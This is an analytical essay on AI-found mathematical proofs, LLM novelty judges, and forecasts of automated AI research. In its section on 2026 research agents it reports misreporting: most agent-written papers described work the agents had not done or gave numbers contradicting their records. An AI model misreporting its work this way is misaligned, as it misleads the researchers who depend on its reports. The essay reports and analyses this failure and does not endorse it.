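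Sums of more numbers were harder. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had built his sets partly from geometric series such as 1, 4, 16, 64. Such series produce a predictable number of coincidences, such as 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 + 0 + 0 + 0, but their numbers grow exponentially. ChatGPT first made an improvement that Rajagopal calls routine. He then asked it, through Gowers, whether any sets of much smaller numbers have similar totals, with no idea whether this was possible.

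ChatGPT started from a set u₁, u₂, ..., uᵣ in which short sums never coincide except by reordering. It then added 0 and a multiple of each member:

0, u₁, u₂, ..., uᵣ, mu₁, mu₂, ..., muᵣ

When m is 4, each u gives one coincidence, u + u + u + u = 4u + 0 + 0 + 0, and there are few others. This is about half as many of the important coincidences as a geometric series of the same length gives, but it is enough for the proof, and the numbers grow only polynomially.

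The starting sets go back to work published in 1938 and 1963, and the rest of the proof closely follows Rajagopal's. He couldn't find the idea of using such sets to control the coincidences anywhere else, and he calls it "completely original" as far as he can tell. ChatGPT came up with it in less than an hour, and he would have been proud to do so after a week or two.

This is better evidence of model-building than the more famous result. ChatGPT had to identify the property of a geometric series that Rajagopal's proof needed (a certain number of pairs in which one number is m times the other) and discard the one it didn't need (the long chain of powers). The original proof doesn't separate these two properties. But Rajagopal asked the decisive question, so the model didn't have to discover which part of the proof to replace. And he can speak only for the literature he knows, which is a small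 part of what the model has read.

### A strip without zeros

The most important result in the October release concerned the Riemann hypothesis. The zeta function's zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that all of them lie on the center line, at 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver at each edge that narrows higher up the strip. In a 199-page proof, OpenAI's model showed that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. Such a result is known as a quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

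As a result, the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10¹⁶, this bound is about 10¹⁴, while the full hypothesis would give about 10⁸. Leech and colleagues quote Calegari, who called the theorem a very strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the full hypothesis.

The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis needed no new concepts, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Mathematicians had long expected that any such proof would need them. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Some of the techniques came from Dunn and from Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University. Leech and colleagues found a new sieve in the paper presenting the proof. A sieve is a tool for estimating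 how many numbers remain after a series of conditions is applied. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

The proof synthesizes known ideas, but the model must have done more than retrieve them, because Dunn and Radziwiłł knew their own techniques better than anyone and had not found the proof. The model's contribution may have been a clearer picture of how the two methods conflicted, or persistence. OpenAI says the result didn't come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computation.

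Specialists describe other proofs similarly. One of OpenAI's ten August results concerns games in which the players can't communicate but share entangled particles. When they play many copies of a game at once, their chance of winning every copy falls as the number of copies grows. Henry Yuen proved in 2016 that it falls at least polynomially, and OpenAI's model proved that it falls exponentially. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the new proof starts where his paper stopped and gets further with tricks that specialists in two other fields probably know between them. A month earlier, he had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem, and it had made little progress. GPT-5.5 had presumably been trained on much of the same literature, so exposure to the tricks probably wasn't enough to produce the proof.

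In some cases, the literature was also misleading. Quanta Magazine reports that Alpöge publicized the construction of an object that an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong, and a model that only repeated what it had read would have repeated the paper's claim. Nature reports that ChatGPT, prompted by a young man with no formal training in mathematics, solved Erdős problem 1196 with a strategy that surprised specialists.

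### Gowers on search and pruning

In August, a few days after OpenAI announced its ten results, Gowers (2026) tried to explain in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* why nearly all of the most famous problems AI had solved by then had an example or a counterexample as their answer. He doubted that models have a special talent for finding examples, since nearly all mathematical research involves looking for something. Someone trying to prove a theorem, for instance, may look for a stronger statement that is easier to prove by induction. The October release supports his doubt, because only 21% of its results were counterexamples and the most important result was a theorem.

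He proposed that two other strengths explain most of the success. Language models have learned a great deal of mathematics, so they will probably find any fairly standard argument that works. They are also fast, so they can try many approaches that fail. They should therefore do best on problems best solved by trying many ideas, not necessarily very new ones, until one works. People may still have an advantage on problems that require thinking more and more deeply until the solution appears.

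Gowers lists eight ways to look for an example, which require different amounts of judgment. You can go through a stock of standard examples, or choose an example at random and show that it probably works. You can also make a guess that you expect to fail, work out what went wrong, and use that to make a better guess. He expects language models to be good at the first two. Learning from failed guesses requires a sense of whether you are making progress, which he calls a "nose". A solver would repair a problem model in the same way.

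Knowing which moves are worth trying matters more for deep problems. Suppose each step of a proof offers ten plausible moves. A model tries all ten, while a mathematician can tell which two are worth trying but works a million times more slowly.

| Steps in the proof | Paths for the model | Paths for the mathematician | Who finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 32 | The model, about 300 times faster |
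| 20 | 10²⁰ | about 1 million | The mathematician, about 100 million times faster |

These numbers are invented, and a real model doesn't try every move. But they show how a system could solve many famous problems without being good at judging which moves are promising, and then fail completely on slightly deeper problems.

Gowers gives two reasons why models might not easily learn to judge which approaches are worth pursuing. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so the training data contains few examples of people deciding what to abandon. And a system that can run a huge search has less need to learn to prune one. In his own sessions with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro, he often got a reply that the question had been reduced to a much narrower one. These replies seemed promising at first, but after five of them there was no obvious progress. He doesn't rule out that models will develop this judgment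 within a year or two.

Another result about the zeta function shows most clearly how a model prunes. Anthropic explains that mathematicians had gradually raised the proportion of zeros proven to lie on the center line to 41.6%. In August, a research version of Claude raised it further. James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide.

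The session lasted 54 hours. According to Anthropic's record, one copy of Claude coordinated the work by sending other copies written instructions. It did almost no mathematics itself and never used the network. The instructions named a target, listed earlier reports to read and usually included the coordinator's forecast of the outcome. Each of the other copies also had to test its argument on a related function for which the Riemann hypothesis is known to be false, because an argument that would prove the hypothesis for that function too must be wrong.

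This looks like the large number of attempts that Gowers describes, but with deliberate pruning. Claude may have retrieved the idea of testing on a related function, since this is a standard precaution among number theorists. The forecasts are more interesting because comparing them with the outcomes would directly measure how well Claude, as coordinator, can tell good lines of attack from bad ones.

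### A test and a standard

Gowers points out that no single impressive proof can settle the matter. An idea that looks like the product of deep thought may come from an argument in the training data, in which case the deep thought was a person's. He suggests giving a carefully designed set of problems to weaker models that have been partly shielded from the mathematical literature, then looking at what the solved problems have in common. If the models mainly solved problems with short proofs and many possible starting points, that would support his hypothesis. He admits the experiment would not be easy.

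He also suggests changing the rewards in training, so that a model loses points for exploring too many dead ends or for taking the answer from the literature. If the model then solved different kinds of problems, the usual rewards would partly explain its current style.

For the best models, Gowers proposes a standard instead of an experiment. He would be confident that they had cleared the hurdle if one produced a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. In the card game Set, each of the 81 cards has four features with three possible values, and you can lay out at most 20 cards without any three forming a valid set. The cap-set problem asks how this maximum grows when the cards have n features. The old upper bounds were only slightly smaller than 3ⁿ, the total number of cards, and the new one was about 2.76ⁿ. Gowers adds that the method was utterly different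 from anything he had thought of trying, and that it prompted a flurry of work exploring what it could do.

The October theorem about the zeta function meets part of this standard. It went far beyond all earlier results, and follow-up work appeared within weeks. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lowered the limit below 7/8 in several stages. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using $\mathbb Q[i]$* (2026) gave another proof, with a much weaker limit of 599/600, using the same numbers a + bi that describe the square grid. But the specialists judged that the original proof combines well-known ideas, which counts against it because Gowers wants a method that nobody would have thought of trying.

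Follow-up papers are also a weaker sign of a new idea than they were in 2016. The second proof ends with a statement that the author provided the idea, GPT-6.1 Sol produced the first version, and the author improved it. When a model can write the first draft, a burst of papers can appear without many people having understood a new technique.

Nobody can yet say what the proof of the Riemann hypothesis contains, though it is the obvious candidate to examine. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code, which independent mathematicians ran through several proof checkers. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "we don't even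 know why the theorem is true". In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), Calegari looks forward to understanding the proof as mathematicians work through it together.

The length of the proof doesn't show how original it is. Lean requires every small step, and a machine-found proof may include long detours, so this one could contain a short and beautiful idea that is hard to see among them. It could also be an enormous assembly of known techniques that no person would have had the patience to complete. For now, the greatest mathematical achievement of any AI is therefore poor evidence about where its ideas come from. None of the results since August clearly meets Gowers's standard, though this one could still turn out to meet it.

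### New combinations and new theories

An audit that finds only familiar ideas in an AI proof may be weak evidence for the retrieval explanation, because a lot of perfectly good human mathematics also combines existing knowledge and techniques, as Gowers pointed out in May. An audit of AI proofs therefore needs a comparison with human proofs of similar importance. Suppose auditors would find no new technique in 95% of proofs that came from general templates and in 80% of proofs by people who had built a model of the problem. If the two explanations start out equally likely, finding no new technique raises the probability of templates only from 50% to 54%. Nobody has published an audit that includes this comparison, so statements that a language model "invented no new machinery" are hard to interpret.

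A stricter test would be whether a model can build new branches of mathematics, which relatively few mathematicians do. Noam Brown said after the August results that the model wasn't doing this, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) make a broader argument about the Navier–Stokes result. They write that mathematicians want to develop concepts and theories, ask new questions and connect distant fields, and that a computer-checked answer does none of this unless it comes with an explanation people can use.

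Their argument persuasively explains what mathematicians value, but it is weaker evidence of how the model found its answer. A system could produce an unreadable proof from a good problem model if nobody had trained it to explain that model. The lack of new theories is more relevant, because a theory needs concepts that no template provides. But the announced projects mostly gave models existing problems and rewarded them for solving them. A mathematician who spent a year answering other people's questions might not produce a new theory either. A fair test would be to have a model develop a theory and see whether mathematicians found it useful, which could take years.

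### Models as judges of novelty

Careful audits take a lot of specialists' time, and OpenAI released 372 results in one day. It would help if language models could do the auditing. Developers of systems that generate research ideas already use language models to judge novelty, and *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works.

Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* tested six language models as judges of originality. The researchers took machine learning papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a major conference, and selected those whose reviewers clearly agreed about originality. This gave them 154 highly rated ideas that reviewers had praised as original and 145 poorly rated ideas whose originality reviewers had disputed. They removed experimental results from the abstracts. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate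 154 ideas, which they assumed were less original than the best human ones.

The next table shows how three of the judges did on the human ideas when they saw one idea at a time and decided whether it was novel. A perfect score is 100.

| Setup | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 80.5 | 75.2 | 66.6 |
| No warning against trivial contributions | 73.9 | 69.2 | 76.6 |
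| Standard, plus five related abstracts | 80.2 | 72.8 | 72.6 |
| Standard, with less reasoning | 73.9 | 70.3 | 72.6 |

GPT-5.4 was the worst of these three judges with the standard instructions, but the best when one warning was removed from them. The results were even less stable when the judges compared two ideas. Telling a judge that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not could change its verdict on more than half of the pairs and shift its accuracy by more than 50 percentage points, sometimes to below chance. Two systems built specially to evaluate novelty did worse than a simple prompt.

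Two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be correct, so the finding of instability holds whether or not the reviewers were right. A developer who wants a high novelty score can evidently get one by changing the prompt. The accuracy figures are less certain, because reviewers' opinions are an imperfect measure of originality and the study excluded every paper on which they disagreed. The study also covers whole ideas in machine learning, and judging a proof technique in number theory may be easier or harder.

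Other studies suggest that language models tend to overrate novelty. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) gave models a research idea, related papers and a scoring guide, and found that they avoided calling ideas "not novel". Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, compared research questions written by models with questions from recent papers. Language models rated the generated questions as highly novel, and favored them even more strongly in direct comparisons. Human experts disagreed with these ratings. Many of the generated questions were narrow or stayed close to the paper that prompted them, but the language models often missed this unless the researchers told them to look for it.

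These studies are also the closest we have to evidence from a science where answers can't be checked automatically, since no program can tell whether a research question in machine learning is worth asking. In a blind comparison of 30 pairs, a computer science professor preferred the human idea to the one from Claude Sonnet 4.5 every time. The professor judged none of the 30 generated ideas novel, although 25 of them came from pairs in which the best AI judge had made the wrong choice.

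This comparison deliberately favored the humans. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more than a year old, was given only the general research area and had one attempt, while its human competitors came from the top tenth of their fields. The result can't show what the best models of late 2026 would propose, but it does show why the successes in mathematics may depend on having a checker. With a checker, a system can try a thousand ideas about a theorem, automatically discard every faulty proof and keep the one that works. Choosing among a thousand research questions requires judgment, and current models' judgments change when someone rewords the prompt.

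## How the distinction changes forecasts of AI research

Some forecasters have argued that language models will stall in research because they retrieve templates instead of building problem models. Research often requires something that isn't in the training data, so a system that can only retrieve should reach a limit. The best-known of these forecasts date from 2024 and 2025, so they are old enough to check against results.

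### Scoring the forecasts

| Forecast | What had happened by early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet, June 2024: a language model probably won't reach 80% on ARC-AGI within a year | o3 reached 87.5% six months later, using a great deal of computation | Wrong |
| Ruthenis, March 2025: longer chains of thought probably won't solve mathematics | Models have solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations and hundreds of smaller ones, but they fail on most open problems they try | Mostly wrong |
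| Ruthenis: reports of AI models innovating on their own will turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked | True of some early claims about Erdős problems, false of the main results since May 2026 | Wrong in mathematics |
| Ruthenis: GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 will bring only subtle improvements | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the games of ARC-AGI-3, against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Wrong |
| Ruthenis: reinforcement learning won't generalize much beyond fields where answers are easy to check | Agents still do badly at open-ended research | Right so far |

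The forecast about mathematics matters most, because *A Bear Case* adds that solved mathematics "might invalidate the rest of my predictions". Ruthenis didn't define "solved". If it means that a model can settle any question someone gives it, mathematics isn't solved, since OpenAI's model made progress on only about 9% of the problems it attempted for the October release. But the retrieval account gave no reason to expect a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem by 2026, and keeping the other predictions because some problems remain open would rest on a technicality. The broad prediction that this kind of AI will only ever be a useful tool has lost most of its support.

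The prediction about easy checks has held up better. Mathematical results can't count against it, since a computer-checked proof is about as easy to verify as any research result can be. Another forecast is still open. Ruthenis doubted that faster proofs would lead to paradigm shifts even in mathematics, because nobody can quickly verify that a new way of looking at a subject is worthwhile.

Chollet told Patel that to change his mind he would need to see "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapts on the fly to a task that is new to it, but he didn't say how many. He also warned that a high ARC-AGI score would mean little if the developer had trained the model on millions of similar puzzles. The hidden-rule games are the best candidates for cases of such adaptation, but his warning applies to them too, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what Astra was trained on.

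He changed his mind in stages. His 2026 position is that reasoning models can adapt within domains they know. As a forecast, this implies that research ability will come first in subjects that the training data covers well, including machine learning, since much of its literature and code is public.

### A project with four new steps

A forecast of AI research depends on how well a model handles new kinds of steps, for which it has no memorized template. Suppose a research project has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. The model succeeds at each of the 16 familiar steps 99% of the time. If it does equally well on the four new steps, the project succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82%. If it succeeds at each new step only half the time, the probability is 0.99¹⁶ × 0.5⁴, or 5.3%. The model would get the same score in either case on a benchmark made up of familiar steps.

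Repeated attempts can close this gap if there is a reliable checker. In 100 independent attempts, the chance that the weaker model succeeds at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.053)¹⁰⁰ = 99.6%

Without a checker, someone has to pick one of 100 results without knowing which are right, so the chance of picking a correct one stays at 5.3%. Choosing the most common answer might help if the project ends in a single number, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, but this is harder to do with research papers, which don't sort as neatly into matching answers.

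The 99.6% is correct only if the attempts are independent. A model that fails because it lacks an idea will probably fail again for the same reason. Suppose that, at some of the new steps, the model always succeeds in half of all projects and never in the other half. The average success rate at each new step is still 50%.

| All-or-nothing steps, out of the four new ones | Success in one attempt | Success in 100 attempts with a checker |
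|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 50% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 25% |
| 4 | 5.3% | 6.3% |

One all-or-nothing step halves the benefit of the checker, and four remove nearly all of it. Success in a single attempt is the same in every row, so a forecaster can't tell from ordinary scores which row applies. A model that relies on templates should fall nearer the bottom of the table, because retrying won't make an unsuitable template fit the problem. A model that learns from a failed attempt and corrects its representation of the problem could do better than the top row.

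Checkers also make mistakes. If a checker passes every right result and one wrong result in 20, only 53% of the results it passes will be right, because the weaker model produces so many wrong ones. Software tests also pass wrong results. According to *Notes*, a list of short research updates from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, project maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes by recent agents that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers may reject working code for its style, so the tests don't pass wrong code quite that often, but code that passes can still fail to do the job.

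The cost of checking also matters. If each check takes days on expensive hardware and the budget covers ten attempts, the weaker model's chance of success falls from 99.6% to 42%, even if the attempts are independent. Checking each step is much cheaper than checking only the finished project. With a check at each step, seven independent tries would raise the chance of completing a new step from 50% to 99.2%.

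The distinction matters most where answers are hard to check, because the gap between 82% and 5.3% remains there. It still matters in mathematics and programming if the model's failures are all-or-nothing.

### Four views of what comes next

| View | Fields with good checkers | Fields without them |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval will cause a plateau | Progress stalls | Progress stalls |
| Templates become general enough | Progress continues | Progress continues, perhaps with a delay |
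| Search makes up for retrieval | Progress continues whatever the mechanism | The mechanism still matters |
| The gap is growing | Rapid progress | Much slower progress |

Ruthenis's forecast belongs in the first row, as does Lunt's, from the 2025 post *My AI Predictions for 2027*. Lunt separates "shallow" thinking, which covers recall and any step-by-step calculation, from "deep" thinking, in which the unconscious mind makes useful new connections. According to the post, language models are good only at the shallow kind. Lunt therefore expects that by the end of 2027 people will broadly acknowledge a plateau, and that AI will produce important scientific breakthroughs only by accident. The post did correctly predict that AI would learn to beat many video games it hadn't played before.

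Lunt argues partly from the transformer's architecture, comparing a language model to a person who may think for ten seconds, must write down one word, and then forgets everything except the words written so far. This is partly wrong, because a transformer keeps its activations from earlier tokens and draws on them later. A conclusion reached in a late layer can get back to an early layer only through the written text, but that limit didn't prevent this year's mathematical results. Lunt already considers Olympiad problems mostly shallow because models have seen millions of similar ones. Calling the Navier–Stokes proof shallow too would preserve the distinction, but the distinction would no longer predict a plateau.

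Patel defended the view that templates become general enough. He asked why it should matter that a model can't leave its training distribution if that distribution contains everything. He cited a Google report that Gemini 1.5 could translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after being given a grammar book and dictionary in its prompt. The model had learned how languages work during training and needed the prompt only for the details of this one. Controlled experiments support Patel's view for new combinations of known skills, but they provide little evidence that models can devise new methods.

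The view that search makes up for retrieval follows naturally from Gowers's suggestion that models succeed by trying a great many fairly standard ideas. It assumes conditions like those in the top row of the calculation above, where attempts are varied and checks are easy and reliable, so it supports a strong prediction about mathematics but almost none about fields like sociology.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they object that most evaluations of this possibility use tasks with easily verified answers, so forecasts based on them may overstate how close that automation is.

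There is good evidence of a gap, but less evidence that it is growing. Showing growth would require repeating the same open-ended tests with successive models, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to do. It's also unclear whether verifiability is the right dividing line. The research group Epoch AI found a speed-up in three of four measures of AI capability, around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was WeirdML V2, in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A computer can score that code, so a missing checker can't explain the lack of a speed-up. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. If that is the reason, the gap is between tasks developers train for and tasks they don't, and a checker matters mainly because it makes a task easier to train for.

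### What prediction loss can show

Another way to forecast is to ignore particular tasks and measure how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for this. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one process, training a network to predict a very large body of data. The usual measure is the loss, or log-perplexity:

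loss = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + ... + log p_N)

N is the number of tokens in a test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, the same as guessing at random among four equally likely options.

OpenAI published the loss for 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code held out for testing. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. With natural logarithms, this means the typical probability of the correct token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

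In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) argues that the data support the title's claim. This refutes some sceptics but not Ruthenis, who expected pretraining to keep lowering the loss without much gain in intelligence, and objected that scaling laws "measure perplexity, not general intelligence". For most of the period, roughly the reverse happened. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

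Loss can't reflect that difference because developers measure loss before reinforcement learning begins. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he publishes Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. The omission is serious here because long chains of thought give a model the most room to build and correct a problem model.

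An average loss can also fall for different reasons. Suppose 95% of the tokens in a sample are routine and 5% require the model to work something out. The average could fall by 0.05 because the loss on each routine token fell by 0.053, with no change in the rest. Or it could fall by 0.05 because every difficult token became 2.7 times as probable. Only the second change would suggest better reasoning, but the published average would be the same in both cases.

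The test sample adds to the problem because held-out code from OpenAI is presumably similar to much of the code that models see in training. It does contain new functions, so predicting it well requires more than stored answers, which is a point in Pachocki's favor. But a model with better templates for code would also do better on it.

There are also mundane explanations for the sudden change in speed. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) writes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years' worth of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim it is established. If gw is right, the loss will soon fall more slowly as the backlog runs out. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI admits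 that the sample is small.

Broader capability indices don't have the same break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis from METR that models differ in how well they use a long output. If it is right, a model could become much better at predicting the next token without improving as much at what it can do over thousands of tokens.

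The faster fall in loss is a reason to expect further progress, but it is weak evidence about new kinds of problem. A more useful test would measure how quickly prediction improves from the first page to the last in documents that describe invented rule systems. A model that builds up a picture of the system should predict the later pages much better. OpenAI could run this test on the same 13 models.

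### What research agents managed in 2026

AI research tasks differ in how quickly their results can be checked. A programmer can tell within minutes whether a bug is gone or a piece of code runs faster. Learning whether a new training method lowers the loss of a small model may take hours or days of computing, and learning whether the gain holds in a large model takes far more. No quick test can show that a research question was worth asking.

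Epoch AI's InnovationEval comes closest to isolating new ideas. Agents must discover a training technique that matches the gain from a recent human invention they have never seen. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report early results for one such invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, even though the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

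This result counts against the view that search makes up for reliance on retrieval, because the agents could measure whether their attempts succeeded. But they could run few checks compared with a system searching for a proof. The comparison also favors the humans, because researchers as a group tried many ideas that failed and Epoch AI chose one that worked. A typical research team with the same budget might not have matched it either.

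In other tests, experts judge the results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) introduces "shadow evaluations", in which an agent works on the central question of a good unpublished paper and that paper's authors grade the agent's work. It covers two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One agent had to find a way to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other had to design a fault detector for a type of neural network. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers.

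Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of *Nature*'s news report, says the system used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of computing credit per paper. The system ran hundreds of experiments and caught its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't backtrack when its method failed, and kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant very little. It left much of its time and computing budget unused. The authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

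A system that doesn't repair its model of a problem would be expected to fail to backtrack, but some outside researchers objected that a better harness might fix this. ARC-AGI-3 gives that objection weight, because two memory settings let models finish games they had appeared not to understand. Two papers are also a very small sample, and their authors, who already had their own answers, may have judged a different approach too harshly.

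Larger tests gave the same overall result. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) tested five models on 25 machine learning challenges. The agents had 12 hours and access to powerful graphics processors, and had to design their own experiments and measures of success. All five models fell below the target. In *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) had nine agents each write 15 follow-ups to papers from several sciences. Scientists at US national laboratories used their own unpublished plans to set the conditions each follow-up had to meet. None of the 135 follow-ups met every condition.

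In that test, 114 of the papers also failed an integrity check, mostly because they described work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. These failures are a serious obstacle to using the agents, but they provide little evidence about retrieval. A developer can check a paper against the agent's records automatically, so training could reduce these failures without making the agent any better at choosing or answering a question.

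METR found a similar contrast when it updated its measurements in November. Its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes fast progress. But according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks have no answer key, so the results depend on METR's judgment, but a developer who wanted to automate METR's research would have to satisfy that judgment.

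### Faster progress inside the companies

These failures seem at odds with evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's review of Anthropic's internal evidence. METR concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the speedup, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

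Outsiders can't check this properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The LessWrong user nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that Anthropic's faster progress may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning rather than from AI improving its own successors. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited that to AI doing the research. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, possibly because large-scale reinforcement learning arrived later there. If a one-time change in training caused the speed-up, progress in 2027 should hold steady at the new, higher speed. If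 AI is improving its own successors, progress should speed up further.

Even if METR is right about the cause, AI could double the pace of AI research without being able to choose good questions. Suppose that tasks whose results can be checked quickly take up half of researchers' time, and AI makes those tasks instant. Research would then go twice as fast. If such tasks took up 90% of the time, it would go ten times as fast. Retrieval combined with search could therefore greatly speed up AI research, though it would still depend on people to do the remaining work.

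The distinction affects how far to extrapolate. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats METR's conclusions as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner, and as moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterwards. Davidson thinks the doubling rules out the most extreme claims about limited computing power, but that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. The first inference is less secure than it looks, because if AI has mostly taken over tasks that are quick to check, its speed on them is a poor guide to when it will manage the rest.

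### Observations that would move a forecast

| Observation | Direction |
|---|---|
| Agents match several human inventions they have never seen, on a modest budget | Full automation of AI research sooner |
| Authors in repeated shadow evaluations start to accept the agents' papers | Sooner, including in fields without good checkers |
| Their scores stay at 1 or 2 out of 6 while coding scores keep rising | Later, with a growing gap between checkable and open-ended work |
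| On steps that are new in kind, 100 attempts succeed hardly more often than one | Later, even where checkers are good |
| A better harness, with no advice about the subject, removes the failure to backtrack | Sooner, because the model already had the ability |
| The pace at Anthropic stays at about twice the old rate through 2027 | Later, since a one-time gain from training becomes the better explanation |
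| The pace keeps rising after people stop choosing the experiments | Much sooner |
| Loss keeps falling quickly, but only on familiar kinds of code | Little change for new kinds of problem |
| Prediction improves much faster within documents about invented rule systems | Sooner, because the models are learning new systems as they read |
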